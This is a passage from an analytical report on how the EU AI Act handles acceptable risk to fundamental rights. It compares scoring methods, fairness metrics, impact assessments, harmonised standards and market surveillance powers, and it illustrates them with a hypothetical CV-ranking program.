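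Mantelero keeps the indices separate, so good data security can't make up for an unfair ranking. Balancing the rights against each other is a separate, later step. The firm learns which rights need attention and whether a safeguard has lowered an index, but not what level is acceptable.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its steps include analysing the system's context, consulting affected people, assessing impacts and planning how to reduce them. Mantelero describes a scoring scheme that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, proposed for HUDERIA. Assessors give a risk up to 6 points for severity and up to 4 for likelihood, then add the two scores.

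The scheme adds points for severity and likelihood instead of multiplying them, but a low likelihood can still offset a grave harm. A risk with 6 points for severity and 1 for likelihood scores 7, the same as a risk with 3 for severity and 4 for likelihood. Adding the points treats one point of severity as equal to one point of likelihood, and nobody has shown that they are equal.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapted a framework from climate research to drafts of the Act. An assessor first describes a realistic scenario using four factors. For the ranking program, they might be:

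- hazard: unrepresentative training data and a model that nobody can explain
- exposure: the applicants and their right to equal treatment
- vulnerability: disability, poverty or a lack of experience with such programs
- response: protections that already exist, such as data protection law

The assessor also considers how these interact. A disability and a foreign degree may together do an applicant more damage than the two would separately. Hazard and response determine the likelihood of harm, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine its severity. A matrix then turns likelihood and severity into one of the Act's four tiers:

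| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

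The boundaries between likelihood levels matter because a serious harm counts as a minimal risk at a likelihood of 19% but as a high risk at 21%. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in some of the boxes differently.

Their second stage tests whether the legal burdens of that tier are proportionate. It uses a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I<sub>x</sub> × W<sub>x</sub>) ÷ (C<sub>y</sub> × W<sub>y</sub>)

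I<sub>x</sub> is how far the legal rules interfere with the value that the system serves, such as public safety. C<sub>y</sub> is how important it is in this case to protect a competing value, such as privacy. W<sub>x</sub> and W<sub>y</sub> are the general weights of the two values. Each variable gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. Novelli and colleagues treat a result from 1 to 4 as proportionate. A lower result suggests that the rules are too soft, and a higher one that they are too strict. They give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for which the result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, the upper limit of the proportionate range.

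The scenario stage could help the ranking firm notice combinations of risks that a simple list would miss. The formula is less useful to the firm because it tests the burden of the law rather than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Novelli and colleagues also recommend their method for risk management under Article 9, although they wrongly assign that duty to the deployer.

Universiteit Leiden's *New article* (2025) introduces work by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos on the severity of effects on rights under the final Act and two other EU digital laws. They think existing methods rely on terms, such as "gravity" and "intensity", that are too vague to measure an interference with. Gasiola and colleagues report that Malgieri and Santos would consider the interference's objective features, how people perceive it, and its adverse effects in real life. For the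 city council that searches applicants' social media, these might be the number of posts it reads, whether applicants feel watched, and how many are rejected because of an old joke.

This describes severity more fully than a single rating from 1 to 5 and covers people who suffer no financial loss. But perceptions vary, and applicants who don't know about the search will not report feeling watched. Malgieri and Santos give probability only a secondary role, so a provider that needs an overall risk rating would still have to decide how to include probability.

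### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Spain's AI supervisor suggests multiplying an impact rating by a probability rating. Suppose the ranking firm rates one risk at 2 for impact and 3 for probability, and another at 5 and 1. The products are 6 and 5, so the first risk seems larger. If the firm instead numbers the five levels of impact 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, to reflect how much worse each is than the last, the products become 6 and 16, and the second risk seems far larger. The order reverses because the firm renumbered the levels, even though its opinion about which harms are worse has not changed.

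Novelli and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. They note that a lower value for the competing principle might move the reoffending example out of the proportionate range. If its general weight falls from 4 to 2, the result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 2) = 8, which is too high. But if the top level also scored 8 instead of 16, continuing the doubling from 1 to 2 to 4, the result would be 4 and the rules would pass. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory values for rights in advance, and suggest that assessors could also compare the rights without numbers.

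Mantelero's separate ratings avoid this false precision, although someone still has to decide whether a high rating and a low one combine into a medium one. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a model that gives each right in the Charter an "Impact Significance" score based on severity and probability. It also has the advantage of keeping the rights separate, but its numerical scores could still suggest false precision. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) instead proposes a qualitative framework for setting out how risk factors interact and affect rights. The formal logic and the software to apply it remain future work.

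### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

Some deployers have to assess risks to rights as well. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use most systems listed in Annex III. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. Banks and insurers must also carry out a FRIA if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

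A city council that uses the ranking program therefore needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but an ordinary private employer does not. For most applicants to private companies, the provider's assessment is the only one the AI Act requires.

The FRIA has to describe:

- how the deployer will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which kinds of people the use is likely to affect
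- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The provider assesses a product that many organisations may use, while the deployer assesses only its own use. The council knows that it is hiring care workers, that many applicants were educated abroad and that two recruiters will check the list, but the firm may know none of this. In similar cases the council can rely on earlier FRIAs or on the provider's assessments, so it may repeat the firm's errors without noticing.

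Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment and to update the assessment when circumstances change, but it does not require the deployer to reduce the risk to a particular level.

The Act requires the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in December 2025, stated that the AI Office was still developing the template with the agency's help. The civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote an unofficial alternative, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which is intended particularly for public authorities and includes five phases and a questionnaire.

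A template would make assessments easier to compare, but it could also encourage deployers to consider one right at a time. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect other rights too. They pay particular attention to people who face several disadvantages at once. Separate entries for sex, age and disability can easily miss these people.

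### One program, several verdicts

Even a provider with complete data must choose what to count. Suppose a program screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 500 qualified applicants, and group B has 300. In both groups, the program selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
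| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |
| Qualified people among those selected | 400 of 450 (89%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| Correct decisions | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |

The program puts group B at a disadvantage when judged by selection rates, which have a ratio of 31 to 45, or 0.69. American guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect, but EU law has no such fixed ratio.

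The program treats the groups equally when judged by error rates, because a qualified applicant from either group has an 80% chance of being selected for an interview. An employer might care more about the share of its interviewees who are qualified, which is higher for group A. The firm could advertise that the program is slightly more accurate for group B.

The conflict follows from the mathematics. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants that the program selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants that it selects. Then:

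selection rate = tp + f(1 − p)

qualified share of those selected = tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, a useful program that sometimes selects unqualified people will produce different results for the two groups on both lines. The firm cannot remove one of these differences without creating another.

For example, it could select 450 people from group B to match group A. Even if these included all 300 qualified applicants, the other 150 would be unqualified. That is 21% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. Or it could select 30 unqualified people from group B instead of 70. Then 89% of those selected in each group would be qualified, but an unqualified applicant from group B would have only a 4% chance of being selected, and the ratio of selection rates would fall to 0.60.

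Which difference matters most depends on one's values. Someone who thinks an employer owes equally qualified people an equal chance will look at error rates. Someone who thinks the gap in qualifications comes from unequal schooling, and that employers should help to correct it, will give more weight to selection rates. It also depends on who decided which applicants were "qualified". If the firm took that label from past recruiters who undervalued group B, equal error rates would show only that the program matches those recruiters' biased judgments equally often for both groups.

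Discrimination law limits the choice but doesn't settle it. Equal error rates might help justify a large gap in selection rates, provided the test of qualification is relevant to the job. The firm can't simply close the gap with a quota, since favouring individual applicants because of their group may also be unlawful.

The Münster law professor warns in an article on the final Act that providers may use this freedom to pick whichever metric suits their business, and that a precise figure can discourage regulators with less technical knowledge from asking questions. Similarly, Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks the interpretation of risk that suits it, for instance to escape stricter rules. In the example, the firm could truthfully report equal error rates and leave out the ratio of 0.69.

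Article 9's rule that providers define their metrics before testing does not fully prevent this, because the firm will usually have seen during development how the program behaves. If it knows that the selection rates differ, it can choose error rates as its metric before testing and still comply. Technical standards might prescribe particular metrics.

### How organisations assess risks to rights now

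FRA's study is the main evidence on what organisations do in practice. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also held a few interviews and focus groups with people whose rights such systems could affect.

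None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Awareness of other rights was low, and many did not know how to assess or reduce such risks systematically.

In some cases, people discussing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA suggests that their knowledge of the system and of the Act may explain the disagreement. Methods that rely on ratings could have the same problem, since people who know a system but can't agree on its legal class may also disagree on whether to rate a harm 2 or 4. A fair test would have several people score the same system independently, which the study did not do.

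With 38 interviews, the study can't show how common these practices are across the EU. It also took place soon after the Act was adopted, when neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applied and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. Some organisations have probably improved since. But the result matches what Yeung and Smuha saw when they tried out the expert group's checklist. Several interviewees thought the Act would help providers build better systems, so the lack of structured assessment may be due more to inexperience than to resistance.

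### Several metrics and written reasons

The Münster article accepts that providers cannot assess risks to rights with numbers alone, and proposes a mixed approach. For each kind of risk, the provider would choose several metrics in advance and quantify what it can. It would add arguments in words, especially about conflicts between metrics, and use tools such as checklists and risk matrices to explain what it can't quantify. It would then decide whether the risk is acceptable, under its governing body's supervision, and record why it resolved each conflict as it did.

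For the screening program, the record would contain both the ratio of 0.69 and the equal error rates. The firm might accept the difference because it had checked that the qualifications were necessary for the job. Or it might find that one of them, such as an unbroken work history, had little to do with performance, and remove it. Either way, a reader could see what the firm knew and challenge its reasons.

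This approach makes selective reporting harder, and it suits harms that have no natural unit. But the provider still chooses the metrics and could leave out an inconvenient one. Risk matrices also bring back the arbitrary boundaries of ordinal ratings. When the metrics disagree, the approach requires an explanation but does not specify which metric should prevail. Two firms could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same figures and both have complete documentation.

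The mixed approach also fits poorly with the marginal-cost rule that the same article defends, because that rule requires harm to be expressed in euros. If the firm describes the harm to group B only in words, managers have no figure to compare with the €200,000 cost of another round of retraining, and they may well give the cost more weight.

A provider could reduce its discretion by writing down a main metric, a limit and the reasons for both before it sees any results, ideally after asking applicants which errors matter most to them. The firm might decide that the chances of selection for equally qualified people from the two groups may differ by at most two percentage points, and that a selection ratio below 0.8 triggers a review of how it defines "qualified". The screening program would meet the limit but trigger the review, so the firm would have to examine its definition before treating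 the equal error rates as reassuring.

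## Whether technical standards can set the threshold

A European standard could specify a metric and a limit for the CV-ranking program, so the firm behind it would not have to choose its own. Its competitors would have good reason to meet the same limit. Standards already set such limits for some physical products. Under the European toy standard, for example, a toy for children under three fails if a loose part fits inside a small test cylinder. The draft standard on AI risk management contains no such limit and leaves each provider to write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Some critics would not want the standards bodies to set a limit, because companies play a large part in writing the standards.

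### How a harmonised standard is made

Standard-setting begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission described the later steps in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

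CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, where experts appointed by the national bodies draft the standards. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the Act and point out problems early, but do not draft or vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for the delayed AI standards. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a standard can now skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and small groups finish the drafting. This saves time, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that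 has changed since the enquiry.

The Commission then checks, among other things, that the standard covers the legal requirements, leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and contains tests that others can repeat. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies from then on. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

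Standards are voluntary, so the ranking firm could show in another way that it meets Article 9, but without the presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, and an annex to the standard lists these.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It can also do so if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", so the legislators evidently foresaw this weakness. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications before the Commission adopts them.

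A system that meets common specifications has the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a standard. Providers have less freedom to depart from the specifications than from a standard, because if they do, they must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. If a standard on the same requirements is later published in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

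Common specifications are the most direct way for a public body to set a threshold for acceptable risk without amending the Act. But in February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning any. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

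One AI standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has completed the process. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es. The standard covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have documented procedures and clear responsibilities. It helps the ranking firm organise its work but does not specify how much unfairness the firm may leave in the ranking.

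The most important standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, a draft standard on risk management. The project began in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* page. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a new text of the risk standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry.

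| Stage | Quality management (EN 18286) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | On a 2025 draft | In 2026; Lithuania opened it on 15 May, and Germany closed it on 11 November |
| Publication as a European standard | By July 2026 | Not yet |
| Reference in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Not yet |

The dates come from the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026), DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The quality standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk standard could be ready before the high-risk duties apply to hiring software on 2 December 2027, although the Commission may again find fault with it.

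The duties will apply even if the standard is late, because the Omnibus set fixed dates. The Commission had proposed in 2025 that they start only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

### What the draft risk standard requires

According to the scope statement that BSI, the British standards body, published for the enquiry, providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

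The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18228:2026* (2026) shows how providers are meant to set criteria for acceptable risk. The provider first adopts a policy for establishing the criteria, then follows one process to set those for residual risk and another for overall residual risk. These match the two judgements in Article 9(5). After adding safeguards, the provider evaluates the remaining risk, checks that its risk control is complete and judges the system as a whole.

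The ranking firm might require that the chances of selection for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. A competitor might allow ten. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data can check whether a program meets them. But a program with a four-point gap would fail the first and pass the second, so an objective criterion can still be lenient.

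If the standard is cited in the Official Journal in this form, the competitor could argue that it is presumed to comply with Article 9 because it followed the process and met the limit it set for itself. The provider's private choice would then have legal weight. The Commission could prevent this by excluding the level of acceptable risk from what the standard covers, but the presumption would then be much less useful to providers.

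One issue in the dispute over ISO 14971, the medical device standard, was whether manufacturers could apply their own criteria for acceptable risk before reducing every risk as far as possible. The Commission would not allow it. The draft AI standard, prEN 18228, follows a closely similar order of steps. The AI Act is worded differently, but a strict reading of "as far as technically feasible" would raise the same conflict if prEN 18228 let a provider stop reducing risk once it had met its own criteria.

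The Commission's checklist could be another obstacle because it rules out arbitrary choice, and it is hard to see how a provider could choose its own limit without some. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product rather than on a company's competence, but the draft has a clause on staff competence. The Commission has already accepted a quality management standard that deals almost entirely with the company, so it probably does not apply this second rule strictly.

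### Risk to the company and risk to other people

Many companies already manage risk under ISO 31000, an international standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI. The Act, however, is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, whoever suffers it.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the ranking program wrongly rejects 50 applicants a year, and each loses €5,000 in earnings on average. One in a hundred brings a claim that costs the firm €20,000. The firm's expected loss is

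50 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €10,000

while the applicants' is

50 × €5,000 = €250,000

Retraining that prevented all these errors for €200,000 would be worth the money if the firm counted the applicants' loss, but not if it counted only its own. A company that uses ISO 31000 can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but the standard does not require it to.

The European drafters have departed from this approach. According to its scope statement, the risk standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The Commission likewise declined to treat ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as sufficient for Article 17, finding that the two texts differed fundamentally in how they understand risk and in what a management system is for. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that the ranking firm has managed the risk to applicants,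 though it may show that the firm is well run.

Considering the risk to others instead of the risk to the provider is an improvement over the "risk appetite" borrowed from corporate practice, but a provider can still choose a generous limit for the harm it may do to others.

### What standards are good at

Standards can draw on knowledge that legislators lack. An engineer who has tested ranking software knows that a small sample can make a program look fair. If the firm tests its program on qualified deaf applicants and sees no wrongful rejection, it needs enough cases, *n*, to satisfy

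0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

before it can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrongful rejection is below 5%. The smallest such number is 59. A standard could require at least 59 cases for such a claim without deciding whether a rate of 5% is tolerable. Rules of this kind would stop providers from benefiting from thin data, and engineers are well placed to write them.

A common method would also make results comparable. If every provider had to report both selection rates and error rates, an employer could compare two programs before buying one, and an authority could see which programs had unusual results.

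The remaining argument is that a standard would give providers certainty, especially small ones with no legal department. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group writing the risk standard. A clear limit would help these firms a great deal. The draft helps them less, because it gives a company with ten employees a procedure but leaves it to set and defend its own criteria. The company also has to buy the documents. DIN charges from €173.40 for the draft of this one standard, and the drafters plan separate standards on other topics, including bias, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

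### Why one general limit would not work

The drafters have a good reason for not setting a numerical limit, because the risk standard is meant for AI systems of every kind, from those that sort CVs to those that handle emergency calls. An error in one case out of a hundred might be tolerable if it moves a job candidate from 40th place to 41st, but not if it delays an ambulance. A limit that suited both would be too general to help determine whether a particular system's risk is acceptable.

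Separate standards for each use could be more specific. Most of the major projects on the Luxembourg sheet cover a property of the system, such as logging or bias, or a technology, such as computer vision. One planned report would give guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but none of the listed projects is specific to recruitment or credit. Even in a standard for recruitment, a single limit might not fit every job.

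The drafters also lack an agreed method for defining acceptable risks to fundamental rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum run by an EU-funded standards project, Prinzie wrote that there were many such methods for health and safety but a lack of them for fundamental rights. Prinzie gave the example of a system that wrongly denies a student a place on a course, and thought that benefits elsewhere could not usually make up for infringing a right. The post asked for suggestions and received one reply, about five months later, which pointed to a document on AI in managing computer networks and gave general advice to involve ethicists and affected people. This thread is weak evidence about a whole committee, but it fits the finding of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that developers did not know how to assess risks to rights.

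Annex F of the risk standard deals with fundamental rights, and the draft quality standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), refers readers to that annex. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights. Technical reports give information and do not set requirements, so this one will not create a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

A limit on discrimination affects people who will never read a technical standard, so its authority depends partly on where it comes from. In *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité*, De Cooman (2025) considers three kinds of legitimacy for fairness standards under the Act. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part, throughput legitimacy on how open and fair the procedure is, and output legitimacy on how good the result is. Good engineering can give a toy safety standard output legitimacy,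 because nearly everyone agrees that children should not choke. People disagree about what a fair ranking is, so input and throughput legitimacy matter more for fairness standards.

The best-known criticism comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) draws on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It accuses large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Google, of pushing for light standards that could severely weaken the Act. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's decision to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

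The figures on participation conflict. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 16% of the representatives in the group's sample came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

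The categories may explain much of the gap. The second figure includes public officials and people who call themselves independent, a label that a consultant for technology companies might choose. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. Outsiders cannot check these explanations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

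The number of participants is also an imperfect measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may have one person to follow ten drafts. National bodies hold the votes, and organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have none. But some of these organisations lead important groups, including Small Business Standards and the trade union confederation, which chairs the inclusiveness group. Partner or liaison status also lets organisations comment on drafts. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 with that status, including a network of national equality bodies.

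The Commission defends industry's role in writing the standards by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies will be the main users. These are good reasons to let companies help write tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how many applicants a program may wrongly reject, since the applicants have at least as much at stake.

The Commission's review cannot fully make up for this either. The Commission checks whether a standard fits the Act but does not otherwise interfere in the technical content. Because the Act sets no level of acceptable risk, officials have little to compare a proposed limit with.

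### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the Commission oversees this process. The group wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents published, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It based its argument on Court of Justice rulings. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

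The Commission answered that these rulings cover only standards whose references are in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude companies that provide AI systems.

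The last point answers only part of the complaint. CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone, and doing so would hardly reduce sales of standards. Keeping secret who said what in a meeting is easier to defend, since experts may then speak more freely. But if people can read a standard for free only after it is part of the law, they learn its content when it is hardest to change.

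The public enquiry partly fills this gap. BSI let visitors read the draft online on the page where it invited comments, while DIN sold it. How easily someone could comment on the same European text therefore depended on which national body they used.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her office's summary of the outcome, reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards in substance and is working to involve civil society. She also suggested ways to get the standards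 bodies to be more open. Her office announced the result two days after the case closed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The outcome supports a narrower criticism than the one Corporate Europe Observatory made. Anjinho thought the process should be more transparent, but she did not find that the Commission had given up control. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission and may come too late to change much in the risk standard, whose public enquiry has already closed in Germany.

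### Remedies, and which of them the law requires

Critics and regulators have suggested several ways to give the threshold a better foundation.

| Remedy | What the law requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-society participation in standards work | Standards bodies must encourage and facilitate it | The EU funds four organisations, which have no vote |
| Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements | Article 96 requires them | Not yet published |
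| Common specifications | Optional, and only under the conditions in Article 41 | None adopted |
| Consultation of affected people by providers | Nothing binding; Recital 65 mentions it | Up to each provider |

The EU already funds some participation. On average, it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants. This money covers standards of every kind, not only AI standards. None of the four exists mainly to defend fundamental rights, although equality bodies and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. More money for such groups would bring expertise that the committee lacks, but it would not give them a vote, and it would help most if it reached them before the drafting was nearly over.

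The Commission's guidelines could do more than technical standards to set the threshold. For example, they could state that a provider of hiring software must count applicants' losses in full, or that a gap above a certain size needs a specific justification. As a public body, the Commission also has a better claim to make such choices than a committee of experts. But it has not yet published the guidelines. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed policy developments on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

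The Act also created an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics, which the Commission must consult when it prepares standardisation requests or common specifications. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat on it. The forum met for only the second time on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*), long after the Commission had made its standardisation requests on AI.

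Providers who consulted affected people would learn from them what an error is like. Applicants might tell the ranking firm that an unexplained rejection does more harm than a slow answer, which would change the firm's estimate of severity. They might also reveal a hazard that engineers had missed, such as the program being unable to read the layout their screen-reading software produces.

Such meetings are less likely to produce a number, since applicants may disagree and those who take part may not be typical. The firm also chooses whom to invite and can ignore what it hears. A trade union or equality body could select the participants instead, and the firm could record which of their objections it rejected and why.

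A harmonised standard could require providers to consult some of the people who would bear the system's errors. Consultation would still be legally voluntary, since a provider may comply with Article 9 without using the standard, but a firm that wanted the presumption of conformity would have to consult them. The ranking firm would still set its own limit, whether two percentage points or ten, but only after hearing from them.

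## What authorities and courts can check afterwards

A provider's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable stands unless an authority or court rejects it. For example, a firm can sell a CV-ranking program without asking anyone for approval, even if the program gives equally qualified men and women chances that differ by ten percentage points. A market surveillance authority may later decide that this difference is too large, and if the firm challenges the decision, a court has to rule on it.

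Each member state chooses the authority that checks most hiring software. The financial supervisor normally checks banks' credit scoring. Data protection authorities, or bodies with the same independence, check systems for policing, migration and the courts.

### What an authority can see

Under Article 74, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, an authority can demand full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. It can get the source code only if it needs it to assess compliance and other tests were insufficient. EU market surveillance law also lets authorities inspect premises unannounced, obtain products under a false identity and take them apart. An authority could therefore run its own set of CVs through the ranking program and compare the results with the firm's risk file, which would be a stricter check than any the firm faced before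 sale.

An authority first needs a reason to investigate. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Reporting works well when a surgical robot injures someone, but a biased ranking rarely produces an incident that anyone notices. The first warning may then have to come from an employee, whom EU whistleblower law protects.

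### The authority's own test of acceptable risk

The procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk. The Act takes its definition of presenting a risk from the general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under that law, a product presents a risk if it can harm protected interests more than is "considered reasonable and acceptable" in relation to its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use.

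This definition is a second acceptability test, and it includes the word "reasonable", which negotiators removed from the test for residual risk in Article 9(5). It also measures risk against the product's purpose, which gives a provider some basis for arguing that usefulness counts. But the definition determines when an authority should step in, not how far a provider must reduce risk, so it is only indirect evidence of what Article 9 means. Like Article 9, it does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the authority applies the test first, and a provider that disagrees has to persuade a court that the authority was wrong.

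Once it suspects such a risk, the authority evaluates whether the system meets all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system fails, the authority must order the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if a product law requires it. Retraining and retesting a ranking program could easily take longer, so the firm may have to suspend sales while it works on the fault.

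If the operator does not act in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. In a dispute over whether a ten-point gap is acceptable, the Commission could therefore end up setting a limit for one hiring program, although it has never set one for hiring software in general.

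If a firm followed a harmonised standard that let it choose its own limit on acceptable risk, an authority can also find fault with the standard. If the Commission agrees, it must start the procedure for challenging that standard. The presumption of conformity therefore makes the authority's case harder, but the authority can still challenge the firm's limit.

### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

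Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can order changes to a system that presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, even if the authority accepts that the firm has met every requirement. It must first consult the relevant body that protects fundamental rights, and the European Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

This power under Article 82 matters most where Article 9 has gaps, because a system whose residual risk really is acceptable should not present an unacceptable one. Article 9(3) excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, which might include the misreading of machine-translated CVs. Article 82 has no such exclusion. It also applies to "operators", who include deployers, so an authority could tell employers to have a person read those CVs. A risk may also grow after sale, for instance if most employers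 in a region buy the same program and one error starts to exclude people from a whole trade.

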